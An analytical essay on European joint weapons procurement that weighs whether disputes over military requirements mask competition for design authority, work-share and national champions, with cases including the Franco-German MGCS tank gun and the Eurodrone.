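# Industrial leadership and work-share as hidden stakes in disputes over weapons requirements

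## How countries agree on a joint weapon, and what they can disagree about

A joint weapons programme is an agreement between two or more states to pay for, develop and usually buy the same aircraft, ship, missile or vehicle. In *The European armaments industry at the crossroads* (1990), the political scientist Andrew Moravcsik ranked the four ways to obtain a major weapon from least to most independent: importing it, building a foreign design under licence, developing one with partners, and developing one alone. Independence is expensive, because development costs much the same whether a country then buys fifty aircraft or five hundred. Heuninckx (2008) argued in *A Primer to Collaborative Defence Procurement in Europe* that, for fighters and other very costly systems, joint development is the only way most European states can both influence the design and afford the result. Heuninckx cites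 an estimate that 59 joint programmes were launched in Europe between 1945 and the end of the century, and puts joint programmes at about a fifth of EU states' equipment and research spending in 2005.

Partners in a joint weapons programme have to agree on military and technological requirements, funding, the allocation of manufacturing contracts, delivery dates and how the programme is run (Keohane, 2002, *The EU and armaments co-operation*). Some never agree on all of these, as with the fighter that France and Germany launched in 2017, that Spain later joined, and that the partners abandoned in June 2026. When talks go badly, governments often blame differing military needs, such as one air force needing a lighter aircraft and another a longer range. Several studies of European cooperation argue that many such disputes are really about who leads the design, whose company survives and who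 gets the work. Whether that is right depends partly on who takes part in the talks, and when.

### From a military need to a signed contract

A programme begins with each country's armed forces setting out an operational requirement, which is what the weapon must be able to do. This determines its size, engine and equipment. If an army insists that an armoured vehicle fit inside a particular transport aircraft, it limits the vehicle's weight, and therefore its armour and engine, before design begins.

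Hayward (1997), in *Towards a European Weapons Procurement Process*, describes drafting such a statement as bargaining among military users, defence ministry officials and their technical advisers. Officers want equipment that can match the most capable likely enemy, and Hayward adds that service chiefs sometimes submit wish lists. Officials want to protect the budget, technical advisers judge what is possible, and everyone has some idea of what the country's own industry can build. By the time a foreign partner appears, the draft is usually already a compromise among many people at home, so the partners have to reopen several national compromises before they can agree on a joint one.

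If the countries' military staffs can agree on what they need, they write a staff target, an early requirement document that comes before the design is fixed. In the 1980s NATO tried to bring countries together at this point, before national preferences hardened. According to Hayward, military planners first estimated what an enemy would be able to do in fifteen or twenty years and what the allies would need in reply. The national armaments directors, the member states' senior procurement officials, then agreed on an outline staff target. An advisory group drawn from industry studied whether companies could build the weapon, the directors agreed on a full staff target, and design began. Hayward places the hardest bargaining over industry and technology at the design stage, after the full staff target was settled.

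The British National Audit Office's *Maximising the benefits of defence equipment co-operation* (2001) covered 64 joint programmes in which Britain took part, and traced 83 per cent of them to working-level contacts between national staffs rather than to high-level forums. One group working under such a forum spent six years on an outline staff target for short-range anti-armour weapons. Members of the group thought the result did not match the actual requirement of any of its nine sponsors. An agreed staff target is therefore weak evidence of what any one army wanted.

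Companies become fully involved when the partners study feasibility. NATO (2015) calls this the concept stage and divides it into two parts, in guidance that members may adapt to their own rules. Interested countries first compare technical solutions, including weapons already on the market. At this point, a company wants the study to favour a design it knows how to build. The countries that want to continue then form a steering committee and a programme office, and begin trading performance against time and cost. Those trade-offs can reopen the operational requirement. A partner that cannot accept the outcome may leave, and NATO's guidance allows for separate or only partly harmonised projects at any point where countries cannot agree on what they need.

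The concept stage ends with a memorandum of understanding, the agreement between governments that is the basis for development. It combines the partners' decisions on technology, money and industry in one package, so a negotiator can compromise on range or weight in return for a better share of the work, or refuse to compromise on weight until the share improves.

Ministers approve the package, and they are responsible for more than defence. In the British system that the National Audit Office described, military staff write down what the user needs. A project team turns this into a technical specification and reports what each option would mean for the country's defence industry. A committee of senior officials and officers then makes a recommendation, based chiefly on value for money, and ministers decide. The committee's chairman told Parliament that ministers might well weigh the industrial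 elements differently, and that it was their job to do so. The auditors reviewed the papers on 17 recent decisions. All 17 took some account of industrial or wider political factors, but only seven quantified them. Ministers from outside defence took part in more than half of the decisions.

Governments usually have to agree unanimously on decisions about a joint weapon. This was the rule in 34 of the 44 British joint programmes for which the auditors had reliable information. Any one partner can therefore block a decision and choose the grounds on which it objects.

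The contracts come last. Development contracts cover detailed engineering and prototypes, and production contracts follow, often for several batches. The prime contractor is the company that holds the main contract and directs the others. Companies want that position, but design authority, the right and responsibility to decide a weapon's design and approve changes to it, matters at least as much. The prime contractor does not always have clear design authority. Heuninckx explains that in newer European programmes, the national companies usually set up a joint venture in which they are both shareholders and subcontractors. The joint venture can hold the main contract while its owners, some of them competitors in other markets, still disagree about which of them has design authority over a part such as the wing.

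### Who gets the work

Each country's industry receives a work-share, its portion of development and production. Countries traditionally set this share by *juste retour* (French for "fair return"), under which a country's share of the work matches its share of the payments or orders. Heuninckx points out that no general document defines the rule. The partners write their own version for each programme. They may apply it to development and production separately or to the whole programme, and may bind companies to it strictly or ask only for reasonable efforts.

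In a hypothetical programme, countries A, B and C order 100, 60 and 40 fighters, and development costs €10 billion. They divide the cost in proportion to their orders, so A pays €5 billion (50 per cent), B €3 billion (30 per cent) and C €2 billion (20 per cent). Each country's companies receive development work worth the same amount as its payment. If C halves its order to 20, the total falls to 180 and C's share drops to about 11 per cent. If the partners then recalculate the shares, roughly €0.9 billion of work moves from C to A and B. C's government therefore has a reason to overstate the number of aircraft it needs, which gives its partners a reason to check its figures.

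Looser versions exist. Britain, France, Germany and Italy founded a joint procurement agency in 1996, known by its French initials OCCAR, which balances work against payments across several programmes and several years. Under its rules as Keohane reported them in 2002, a country's industry had to receive work worth at least 66 per cent of what its government paid into a programme. In the invented case, C's companies would be sure of €1.32 billion, and the remaining €0.68 billion could go to the best bidder anywhere. (What the strict rule costs in efficiency is a dispute of its own.)

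However, work of equal value can differ in how technically demanding it is. B's €3 billion might pay its engineers to write the flight-control software, or to build the undercarriage and do a great deal of routine assembly. Moravcsik notes that partners negotiate the individual tasks carefully and generally try to share the technically demanding ones fairly. Design authority is harder to share, because even if two companies each build half a wing, someone has to decide its shape.

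The stakes are highest for a national champion, a company that its government treats as too important to lose. Such a company is usually the country's only maker of a class of weapon. Moravcsik describes the pressure on governments to give these firms a steady flow of contracts. Analysts of the arms industry call this pressure the "follow-on imperative". A major weapon stays in service for two decades or more, so a company that misses one large contract may not survive to compete for the next. A government that gives up the lead on one fighter may reasonably doubt that it will still have a company able to lead on another.

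Little of this reasoning reaches the formal agreements. The National Audit Office found that memoranda of understanding usually define a weapon's performance closely, but most leave out the industrial and political aims of cooperating, even where those aims may have been a major reason for a government to join. The auditors explain that such aims are hard to define and measure. As a result, the agreements set out the military argument at length, while researchers have to look for the industrial motive in interviews, internal papers or conduct. The omission of industrial aims from an agreement does not show that they were unimportant or that anyone was hiding something.

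### What the proxy claim can mean

The proxy claim is that disputes stated as operational requirements often stand in for disputes over design authority, national champions and work-share. Moravcsik comes close to this claim, arguing that governments had to decide which firms should keep designing and producing weapons, and that disagreement over this had blocked recent proposals for large European projects "more than any other". This is a claim about what prevented agreement, and it leaves open whether the officers who defended a requirement believed in it. People who repeat the proxy claim often mix up three different accusations.

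Suppose that in the invented case B insists on a fighter weighing no more than ten tonnes, A wants twelve, and the talks stall.

The limit may be a pretext, meaning that B's air staff does not believe in it, or does not much care, and B's government uses it to keep A's company from leading or to leave the talks without blame. Governments sometimes state requirements for reasons other than need. The National Audit Office observed that when countries declared their future equipment plans to international bodies, their motive might be marketing or access to technology. Proving a pretext requires evidence of what B's officials believed, such as internal papers that contradict the public position or a demand that surfaced only when the work-share talks went wrong. B later buying a twelve-tonne aircraft without complaint would also be evidence, although its air force might have changed its mind.

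Or the limit may be a tailored requirement. B's officers sincerely want a ten-tonne aircraft, but they settled on that weight with a design in mind that B's champion already had ready. Hayward thinks this likely wherever a country makes its own weapons, because those who draft requirements tend to stress the features that domestic manufacturers are good at. Industrial interests can therefore shape NATO's staff target even if industrial bargaining formally starts after it. Proving that the officers are sincere doesn't rebut this accusation, which already grants that they are. It is more useful to check whether the company's design came before the air force's number, and whether air forces with similar missions but no domestic aircraft industry set similar limits. Even then, cause and effect are hard to separate. Hayward describes a loop in which military doctrine steers research spending,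 and the resulting technology confirms the doctrine. After thirty years of this, a requirement may closely fit a company's strengths only because the company has listened to its main customer.

The remaining possibility is an outweighed requirement. B's air force wants ten tonnes for good military reasons and would want it even if B had no aircraft industry, but B's government cares more about keeping its national champion designing fighters. The evidence for this has to come from choices, such as whether B would take a ten-tonne aircraft under A's leadership or a twelve-tonne aircraft under its own. Governments rarely face such a clear choice. The closest equivalent is a negotiation in which the partners settled either the military requirement or the leadership and still fell out over the other.

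The same evidence can fit more than one of these accounts. If B drops the ten-tonne limit as soon as its company wins design authority, the limit may have been a pretext, or it may have been a real need that B traded for something it valued more. Only evidence about what the air staff believed can show which. The difference matters because giving up a real requirement, unlike dropping a pretext, leaves a country's pilots with an aircraft that suits them less well.

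There are three explanations for why partners disagree over requirements. The first, the proxy claim, is that governments argue about the weapon because they are competing for industrial leadership, work and the survival of their companies. The second is that their military needs differ, because armed forces with different geography, doctrine and replacement dates would want different weapons even if they had no companies to protect. The third is that control of the design is itself a military need, because a country that cannot modify, repair or resupply a weapon without a partner's consent cannot be sure of having it in a war.

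## The case that industrial interests drive the disputes

People who think industrial interests drive the disputes start with Western Europe's excess capacity. In the late 1980s the region had more arms factories and design offices than its governments could keep busy, and an executive at the French missile company Matra put the excess at 60,000 jobs in France alone. Building one joint tank or fighter instead of three national ones would have reduced the excess, but it would also have left some design offices without work. Moravcsik blamed disagreement over whose offices should lose out, more than anything else, for the failure of large joint projects.

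He drew this conclusion from interviews and case studies for a Harvard dissertation, but did not extend it to the 1950s and 1960s, when he allowed that talks may have failed over geopolitical priorities or operational military concerns. The later failures he listed were France's exit from the European fighter talks in 1985, West Germany's withdrawal from an earlier Franco-German tank, Britain's decision to build its own Challenger tank, and many transatlantic projects. All involved pressure from interest groups and officials to protect home industry and keep it free to export. Security reasons for buying at home were, in his words, "rarely of decisive importance". Governments reportedly had quite short lists of equipment that they refused to buy abroad purely for security reasons.

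Rising fixed costs and falling export orders plausibly increased industrial pressure. Fixed costs, mostly development, had reached 30 to 40 per cent of the total cost of a fighter that one European country developed alone. Exports had helped to spread those costs, but orders from developing countries collapsed in the mid-1980s. Dassault, the French maker of combat aircraft, had to build about 40 aircraft a year for export to avoid a radical restructuring, but it won only one new foreign order in 1986 and 1987. The next fighter therefore mattered more to the company than an ordinary contract.

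Exports also give a company an interest in the weapon's characteristics, because a company that depends on foreign sales wants an aircraft that foreign air forces can afford. DeVore and Weiss (2014), in *Who's in the cockpit?*, report that Dassault exported 1,717 of the 2,841 combat aircraft it built between 1960 and 1995, many of them lightweight Mirages. The three joint aircraft in which Britain took part, the Jaguar, Tornado and Eurofighter, were more specialised, and exports made up 387 of their orders, or 26 per cent. A company with Dassault's customers may lose sales if it builds a heavier aircraft, whatever the French air force thinks of it.

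### When companies get their way

Companies nearly always lobby, so the useful question is when governments give in. Moravcsik's later chapter, *Armaments Among Allies* (1993), treats European weapons collaboration between 1975 and 1985 as international bargaining tied to domestic politics. A government has to find terms that its foreign partners will accept and that powerful groups at home will not block. The chapter attributes the outcomes mainly to conflicts of interest between governments and firms. On this account, a minister can sincerely want a joint weapon and still be blocked by the national champion.

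DeVore and Weiss think that industry's influence depends on the country. They compare French and British decisions on whether to develop combat aircraft with partners, drawing heavily on British government archives. The two states were similar in size, resources and military ambition, yet Britain repeatedly joined projects that France avoided or left. DeVore and Weiss attribute the difference to institutions. French officials and executives belong to the same close networks, so a large contractor can in effect veto a decision it dislikes. Émile Blanc, who ran the French procurement agency during the fighter talks of the 1980s, had graduated from the same two engineering schools as Serge Dassault and later headed the state-owned engine maker Snecma. British governments kept their distance from manufacturers and imposed joint projects on them, even when the companies lobbied for promising designs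 of their own.

If they are right, one side in a dispute over a requirement can be using it to protect its industry while the other is not. A French negotiator may be defending a number that suits France's national champion, while the British negotiator has already overruled Britain's.

One of DeVore and Weiss's cases also fits poorly with Moravcsik's dates. In the mid-1960s Britain and France planned a joint swing-wing aircraft, whose wings would sweep back for high speed. France withdrew in 1967, which DeVore and Weiss attribute to Dassault having its own swing-wing aircraft, the Mirage G. Dassault and the procurement agency then dropped the Mirage G in favour of the Mirage F1, which was smaller and had ordinary wings. France probably did not hold the swing-wing requirement very firmly, since it left the joint project and then bought an aircraft without that feature, although a tight budget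 could have led to the same decisions. Paul Stehlin, a former chief of staff of the French air force, complained that procurement usually served the desire "to create and support an important industry" more than any concern for how well the weapons worked.

Governments may also have industrial aims without any company pressing them. Calcara (2018) found that the British, French and Italian governments consistently sought more European cooperation because they expected it to strengthen them in the international arms market. But they refused to join initiatives from which other countries would gain more, even when they had strong strategic reasons to take part. Political scientists call this a concern with relative gains.

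As an invented example, suppose the aircraft industries of countries A and B each score 10 on some scale of skill and sales. A joint fighter would raise A's score to 16 and B's to 13. A government that looked only at its own gain would sign. But B's government expects the two industries to compete for export orders in fifteen years, and the project would leave B's industry three points behind. It may therefore refuse a deal that would make B better off. B's government would find it much easier to tell its ally that the aircraft is too heavy than that the deal helps the ally too much.

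Moravcsik and Calcara would therefore expect different remedies for a failing project. If a company is blocking the deal, its government might compensate it with another contract. If the government itself fears falling behind, its partner has to give up part of the lead. Both arguments explain why governments refuse to cooperate, but neither shows that a stated requirement was insincere. The proxy claim also requires evidence that the wish to protect an industry led governments to argue over a weapon's weight or dimensions.

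### How a requirement selects a supplier

The process starts with the design team. A company that loses a major contract can survive on repairs and subcontracts, but its designers leave or retire, and it cannot easily rebuild the team ten years later. Work-share alone may not prevent this. DeVore and Weiss mention the Spanish company CASA, whose ability to integrate a whole aircraft gradually declined while Spain took part in one joint project after another. CASA had work throughout but lacked practice in designing a complete aircraft. For this reason, a company may reject a generous share of the production if a rival keeps design authority.

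When a company is a national champion, its problem becomes the country's. Steinberg (1992), in *The Transformation of the European Defense Industry*, a study for the RAND Corporation, traces national champions to home markets too small to sustain much competition. A technical requirement that rules out one of a country's three engine makers can leave the others eligible, but if the country has only one, the requirement excludes its whole national industry from that part of the work.

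A requirement can do this without naming a company or even the relevant component. In the case of the invented fighter, B insists on ten tonnes and A wants twelve. If both air forces want 7.5 kilonewtons of thrust per tonne, the ten-tonne fighter needs 75 kilonewtons and the twelve-tonne fighter needs 90. Now suppose B's company makes a 75-kilonewton engine and A's makes a 90-kilonewton one. B's engine is too weak for the heavier aircraft, and A's would be bigger and use more fuel than the lighter one needs. The weight limit therefore decides who supplies the engine, even if the negotiators never mention engines.

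Officials sometimes try to avoid this by specifying what a weapon must achieve and leaving the design open. An army can ask for a gun that defeats a certain thickness of armour at two kilometres without specifying a calibre. That helps, but someone still has to choose the thickness, and that choice can decide which company wins. If one company's gun penetrates 900 millimetres and its rival's penetrates 1,000, a requirement of 950 rules out the first gun.

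One reason to use military language for an industrial aim is legal. Article 223 of the 1957 Treaty of Rome, now Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, lets a member state take the measures it considers necessary to protect the "essential interests of its security" connected with the production of or trade in arms. A government can invoke security under this article to keep an arms contract at home, but it cannot invoke the need to save jobs. The article also forbids measures that harm competition in products not intended for specifically military purposes, and Steinberg notes that the European Community applied its public procurement rules to goods with both civil and military uses, even when a defence ministry was buying them. A ministry that wants ordinary lorries therefore has to consider foreign bids, but it has a much better case for the exemption if it requires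 armoured cabs.

However, the treaty explains less about joint programmes than about national ones. Two governments negotiating over a tank do not need to invoke Article 346 against each other, and they discuss work-share quite openly. Steinberg expected most large European programmes to be joint ones in which every national champion had a guaranteed share. The reasons for putting an industrial demand in military terms are probably more political. A minister can defend a larger gun in parliament by pointing to the enemy's armour, while saying "our factory needs the order" invites questions about price. A military need is also harder for a partner to bargain away. If France says that its company must lead, Germany can say the same of its own, but it cannot so easily answer a claim about what French soldiers need to survive.

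### The gun for the Franco-German tank

The gun of the Main Ground Combat System (MGCS) shows how closely a numerical requirement can be tied to a company. France and Germany launched the programme in 2017 to replace the French Leclerc and German Leopard 2 tanks with a new tank and uncrewed vehicles. DW's *Why are Europe's biggest defense projects in trouble?* (2026) describes it as half of a bargain in which Germany would lead on the tank and France, through Dassault, on a new fighter. KNDS, a joint venture between the makers of the two existing tanks, Germany's Krauss-Maffei Wegmann and France's Nexter, was originally meant to lead the MGCS. Germany then insisted on bringing in Rheinmetall, the German gun and ammunition maker. Defense Magazine's *End of an Era?* reports that this upset the balance and set off disputes over work-share, the turret and the gun.

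Rheinmetall had designed the 120 mm gun of the Leopard 2 and, according to Meta-Defense's *Nexter challenges Rheinmetall with its ASCALON cannon for the MGCS program* (2021), considered its experience and reputation enough to win the MGCS gun. It had been showing a 130 mm successor since about 2016. Nexter, which now trades as KNDS France, had fired a 140 mm gun from a Leclerc chassis in 2019 and presented a new design, ASCALON, in April 2021. *Nexter unveils ASCALON, its concept for next-generation main battle tank armament*, by Kotlarski and Cranny-Evans, describes ASCALON as the company's proposed basis for joint development of the MGCS gun.

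So a requirement for a 140 mm bore would exclude Rheinmetall's gun. One for 130 mm would favour Rheinmetall, but less decisively. In Defence Industry Europe's *A mature solution proven through successful tests*, KNDS says the mount of its ASCALON gun accepts any barrel from 120 to 140 mm, and that changing the barrel takes less than an hour. The company has demonstrated the 120 and 140 mm barrels and could presumably make a 130 mm one. A third possible requirement, that the tank be able to move to a larger calibre later, matches the main selling point of the French design, even though it specifies no calibre and sounds neutral.

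There are real military arguments on both sides. At equal gas pressure, the force on a projectile grows with the square of the bore, so a 130 mm gun pushes about 17 per cent harder than a 120 mm gun, and a 140 mm gun about 36 per cent harder. This is only a rough guide to performance, because actual guns also differ in barrel length and pressure. An army that expects much better armour on enemy tanks in the 2040s has reason to want a larger gun. But the volume of each round grows faster than the force. If rounds kept the same proportions, the space that holds thirty 120 mm rounds would hold about 23 of 130 mm or 18 of 140 mm. A crew that expects long engagements far from resupply might prefer a smaller gun and more rounds.

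KNDS France addresses the problem of bulk with a telescoped round, in which the projectile sits partly inside the propellant case. The 140 mm version is 130 cm long, according to the EurAsian Times (2026). The company also argues that an army could start with the current NATO standard of 120 mm and move up when the threat requires it. Defence Industries' *KNDS Unveils Next-Generation Main Battle Tank* (2026) reports that ASCALON has fired about 300 rounds, including a series in Portugal in January 2026 from a demonstrator tank with a remotely controlled turret. Rheinmetall can reply that its gun requires a smaller increase in size and that the Leopard 2 already carries a Rheinmetall gun, so an officer judging honestly could choose either.

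The choice of gun also matters a great deal commercially, because it determines which ammunition an army buys for decades, and Rheinmetall is Europe's leading ammunition producer. In early 2025 the partners set up a project company in Cologne, owned in equal shares by KNDS Deutschland, KNDS France, Rheinmetall and the French electronics company Thales, so French and German companies held half each. This equal split could not settle who would design the gun, because the tank needs only one.

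Of the three accusations in the proxy claim, tailoring fits this dispute best. Rheinmetall exhibited its 130 mm gun before the two governments launched the programme, so the company had chosen its calibre before there was any joint requirement. One would expect that order if requirements follow products, but also if guns take a long time to develop and armies choose from what is available. The two companies also competed publicly under their own names, so their rivalry was not hidden. The dispute is good evidence that a calibre can decide a contract, but much weaker evidence that either government used a calibre to hide its interest in a contract.

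By late 2026 the choice of gun mattered less than whether there would be a joint tank at all. In June, Rheinmetall's chief executive, Armin Papperger, told a German newspaper that France was discussing cutting its planned budget for the programme by more than half (AFP, *German defence giant warns on future of European tank*). He added that the companies had so far received only €25 million. That same month KNDS offered a stopgap tank with a hull derived from the Leopard 2A8 and a 120 mm ASCALON gun that could later be converted to a larger calibre (Großwald, *KNDS Launches the CAPINT Interim Tank as MGCS Funding Comes Into Doubt*). Germany had begun a similar effort in December 2025, when an existing joint venture between Rheinmetall and KNDS took on the development of a new tank (Shephard Media, *Eurosatory 2026*, 2026).

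On 8 October 2026 the chief of the French defence staff, General Fabien Mandon, told a parliamentary committee that Germany had withdrawn from the joint MGCS tank project. His office issued a clarification that night, and the next day the French and German defence ministers said that the project was going ahead. Großwald's *Germany Has Left the MGCS Tank, France's Chief of Defence Staff Says* (2026) reports that France has nevertheless delayed the tank's entry into service from about 2040 to the late 2040s and is starting work on an intermediate tank. France expects to retire its Leclerc tanks around 2037. There was also talk of limiting the joint work to a digital network linking the two armies.

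Mandon's testimony to the committee about the armies supports the industrial explanation. *After the Fighter, the Tank* (Tran, 2026) reports him saying that French and German land forces had worked together for several years on what a future tank should look like, and that this had not been a waste of time. The bad news, he said, was industrial. Defence specialists told Tran that the general had confirmed their suspicion that diverging industrial and commercial interests had undermined the project. Still, officers can study a tank together for years without agreeing on one, and a general has an obvious reason to blame the failure on something outside the armed forces. Funding and scheduling may have done as much damage as the companies did. The programme had paid its contractors only €25 million in nine years and was never on course to deliver a tank by the time the Leclerc retires.

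### Whether the researchers chose convenient cases

Moravcsik's later cases are all failures, which invites the complaint that he found industrial pressure because he looked where it was likely to be. If companies had fought over design leadership in nine out of ten projects that collapsed, but also in nine out of ten that went ahead, the first figure would not show that these fights caused the collapses.

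Moravcsik says that *juste retour*, with all the bargaining it brings, has been the basis of nearly all successful European joint projects. Industrial rivalry was therefore present in projects that produced aircraft and missiles as well as in those that produced nothing. This counts against the simple argument that industrial interests cause failure. It does not rule out a narrower version, in which projects fail when governments cannot find an industrial settlement that each of them can accept. The narrower version is harder to test, because a researcher who knows that a project failed can always conclude that no acceptable settlement existed. Testing it would require evidence from before the collapse of what each side was prepared to accept.

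DeVore and Weiss are less exposed to selection bias because they hold the type of weapon constant and include decisions to cooperate as well as refusals. Some of those decisions went against the wishes of strong companies, and the British cases show that companies do not always win. Calcara also looks at governments that both sought and refused cooperation. But combat aircraft are among the most expensive weapons a country can develop, and France and Britain have unusually large arms industries. Moravcsik estimates that in the late 1980s France obtained 80 per cent of its major weapons from domestic production and Britain 75 per cent, against 45 per cent for West Germany. Evidence from the two countries with the most to protect will tend to make industrial protection look important. Little can be inferred from it about what Norway or Belgium argues for, since neither has a fighter company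 to protect.

Successful projects can also point to a different cause. DeVore and Stai (2019), in *When Collaboration Works*, argue that shared threats and formal alliances explain why some governments carry joint projects through. This is compatible with the earlier study, also co-written by DeVore, that found French contractors able to veto government decisions. In their 2019 account, military headquarters and company managers may both decide at some point that a project no longer serves them, and a government needs a powerful reason to overrule them, which a common enemy provides. Industrial resistance is still a normal obstacle in this account, but so is military resistance.

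The events of 2026 are hard to explain on that view. France and Germany are allies, both regard Russia as a threat, and both have raised defence spending since the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, yet they gave up their joint fighter in June and were publicly contradicting each other about the tank by October. The companies may have become too strong for even a serious threat to change their positions. Alternatively, the threat itself may have worked against cooperation, since a government that fears a war within ten years may prefer a modified Leopard soon to a better tank in the 2040s.

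## The case that military needs really differ

During the Cold War, the NATO forces in West Germany prepared to fight the same enemy on the same ground, yet Hayward observes that they rarely came up with shared equipment requirements. Industrial protection explains part of this, but the armed forces also had reasons to disagree that had nothing to do with companies.

### Why allies want different weapons

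One reason military needs differ is distance from the enemy. Hayward recalls that the Luftwaffe might have come under attack within minutes of a first alert, while the Royal Air Force had time to wait for a threat to reach British airspace. If an attacker flies 15 kilometres a minute, a fighter base 100 kilometres from the border has less than seven minutes' warning, and one 900 kilometres away has an hour. The nearer air force wants an aircraft that takes off and climbs quickly. The other can use the hour to meet the attacker far out over the sea, so it cares more about fuel, radar range and the number of missiles.

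Geography affects ships similarly. The Royal Navy expected to operate worldwide, including in the roughest oceans, and wanted missiles with enough range to defend a convoy. Italy planned mainly for the Mediterranean, where warning times are short, so it insisted on good short-range air defence. An army that has to fly its vehicles to a distant war cannot armour them as heavily as one that expects to fight at home. Chatham House's *The FCAS fighter jet looks like it's dead* (2026) notes that France wants its next fighter to carry nuclear weapons and land on an aircraft carrier. Germany mainly wants a conventionally armed aircraft that flies from land.

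Some differences in military needs come from personnel and politics. British and German planners disagreed over whether the Tornado should have one seat or two, partly because their countries had different numbers of aircrew. Conscript armies may prefer simpler equipment because their soldiers have less time to learn it. German governments often hesitated over aircraft built to strike deep into enemy territory because such aircraft might suggest aggressive intent.

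Countries also replace their equipment at different times. Hayward thinks governments have more freedom over timing than they admit, and that a five-year gap between two countries' dates need not prevent a joint programme if both dates are nearly a decade away. Italy kept its F-104 fighters well past their useful life and leased Tornados while it waited for the Eurofighter. But some dates are hard to move. By 1995 aid and relief flights had nearly worn out the British and Italian C-130 transport aircraft, and both governments ordered new American ones rather than rely entirely on the planned European Future Large Aircraft. A military communications satellite has an even firmer deadline, because its power source runs down.

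Countries also differ in how much extra performance is worth to them. With €6 billion, a country can buy 60 fighters at €100 million each or 75 at €80 million. A country with a long border to patrol may sensibly choose the 75, while one that expects to attack well-defended targets may prefer the 60 better aircraft. According to Hayward, small states are the most likely to leave a programme when costs rise, because their equipment budgets are smaller and less flexible.

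### Requirements that partners cannot average

If one country wants a fighter in 2034 and another wants it in 2038, negotiators may be able to get both to accept 2036. Compromise is much harder when the countries disagree about whether the fighter must operate from aircraft carriers.

If a carrier's catapult pushes an aircraft of mass m with a force F along a track of length L, the aircraft leaves at a speed v given by FL = ½mv², ignoring its own engines and the ship's movement. The aircraft must leave fast enough for its wings to hold it up, and for a given wing, the square of that speed is proportional to the mass. The energy required, FL, is therefore proportional to the square of the mass, so an aircraft 25 per cent heavier needs about 56 per cent more energy from the catapult.

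A larger wing would lower the take-off speed, but it adds weight and takes up space on a crowded deck. Weight also makes landing harder, because the arrestor gear, the cables that catch a hook under the aircraft's tail, must stop the aircraft within a short distance. The aircraft also needs a strong hook and undercarriage, which are extra weight with no benefit for an air force that flies only from runways.

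Range and weapon load push the weight up. In a hypothetical fighter, structure, engines and equipment make up 55 per cent of the take-off weight and fuel makes up 30 per cent, which leaves 15 per cent for weapons. If it carries three tonnes of weapons, it weighs 20 tonnes. If the air force wants about 12 per cent more range and the engines and aerodynamics are no more efficient, the fuel share has to rise to roughly 33 per cent, which leaves 12 per cent for weapons. To carry the same three tonnes, the fighter must then weigh 25 tonnes. This small increase in range adds a quarter to the weight because the extra fuel requires a larger airframe and more powerful engines, which in turn need more fuel.

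If the navy's catapult can launch no more than 21 tonnes, a compromise aircraft of 22.5 tonnes is useless to both services because it is too heavy for the ship and cannot reach the air force's targets.

Partners can get around the problem at extra cost. The navy could launch the heavy fighter with its tanks partly empty and refuel it in the air, which would mean buying tankers. Or the partners could build two versions and lose part of the saving that brought them together. France and Germany tried something similar with the Tiger attack helicopter, asking industry for one airframe with three sets of weapons and equipment. In 1987 rising costs led them to simplify the programme so that both countries would buy more or less the same helicopter. Their armies may really have preferred different helicopters, but the two countries gave up most of the differences when they became too expensive.

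Two requirements can be physically incompatible even if the air force did not need the extra range. A company that already has a 25-tonne design might have influenced the range requirement.

### What studies of harmonisation found

Hayward treats harmonisation, or turning several national requirements into one, as the central problem of European procurement. His cases include the Eurofighter and the French Rafale, the Tiger, the failed NATO frigate and its successor Horizon, and the Future Large Aircraft. In his account, even when partners agree on a general need and a date, the details of a complex weapon are the hardest part to settle, and industrial interests can then make the result disastrous. Most of these cases therefore have both military and industrial causes, and it is difficult to say how much each contributed.

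The Future Large Aircraft, a military transport, comes closest to separating differences in military need from industrial interests. There was little or no chance that any European country would build such an aircraft alone, so no government was protecting a national rival to it. The states still could not agree on its timing, numbers or characteristics. Hayward suggests that transport aircraft may have lacked a powerful sponsor inside defence ministries, but that is not an industrial explanation, and not quite a difference in need either. Industrial interests also remained, because companies could still fight over their shares of the joint aircraft.

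Agreement on a requirement may not lead to a shared weapon, as an earlier NATO scheme shows. From 1959 the allies agreed on fifty statements of basic military requirements, but few led directly to production. Many governments joined the preliminary development of a weapon and then bought something else, because they faced little or no penalty for leaving. NATO abandoned the scheme in 1966.

European governments' purchases from the United States are the hardest evidence to reconcile with the military explanation. Hayward finds it "always amazing" that these governments struggle to agree on a common requirement, yet each seem satisfied with the same piece of American equipment. Chatham House lists Britain, Italy and Germany among the buyers of the American F-35 fighter. If their needs were incompatible, they should have had trouble buying the same aircraft.

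Air forces that buy the F-35 may still have different needs. The aircraft comes in several versions, and Britain is buying two of them, so its customers do not all fly the same aircraft. Buyers also have less influence over a finished aircraft than over one still being designed. Heuninckx explains that partners who develop a weapon together have to harmonise their requirements, whereas those who produce another country's weapon mostly accept the requirements of the country that developed it. An air staff can ask for more range in a design on paper without losing anything it already has, but the seller of an existing aircraft can refuse such a request. European air forces probably have different preferences but would give up many of them for an aircraft with a known price and delivery date.

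Maulny, Liberti, Keohane and colleagues (2007) put more of the blame on industry in *Lessons learned from European defence equipment programmes*, written for the EU Institute for Security Studies. They drew on research (dated by Heuninckx to November 2006) that four European institutes had carried out for the European Defence Agency. They describe government protection of national defence industries as one of the main problems in past programmes, and find that cooperation gets harder as more governments and industrial interests take part. They also think that buying weapons together brings governments' views on security closer. If so, some differences in need result from decades of separate planning and may shrink once countries start to cooperate.

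However, a project can succeed even if its partners' requirements differ. DeVore and Stai trace successful projects to shared threats and alliances, and they give two reasons why alliances help. Allies gain more from common equipment because only they benefit from being able to operate it together. They also run less risk of a partner cutting off supplies, because either a formal arrangement covers this or neither side wants to endanger the alliance. A minister who values these benefits can tell the air force to accept the 20-tonne fighter and buy tankers.

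This helps to explain why governments overrule their officers, but it is less useful for comparing projects within Europe. Nearly all the countries in this history belonged to NATO throughout, so membership alone cannot explain why the same allies finished one weapon and abandoned another. The strength of the shared threat would have to explain most of the difference, and officials in neighbouring countries often judge that threat differently.

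### The Eurodrone's two engines

The Eurodrone is a large surveillance drone, able to carry weapons, that Germany, France, Italy and Spain set out to develop as an alternative to the American Reaper. Avionews dates the definition study to 2016 and the main contract to February 2022, when the four countries ordered 63 aircraft in 21 systems for about €7.1 billion. Airbus's German defence business leads the work, with Dassault, Italy's Leonardo and Airbus in Spain as major subcontractors. The Eurodrone has two engines, unlike the single-engine Reaper. Shephard Media reports that France and Germany disagreed over the number of engines, and over how to balance size and capability against cost and redundancy.

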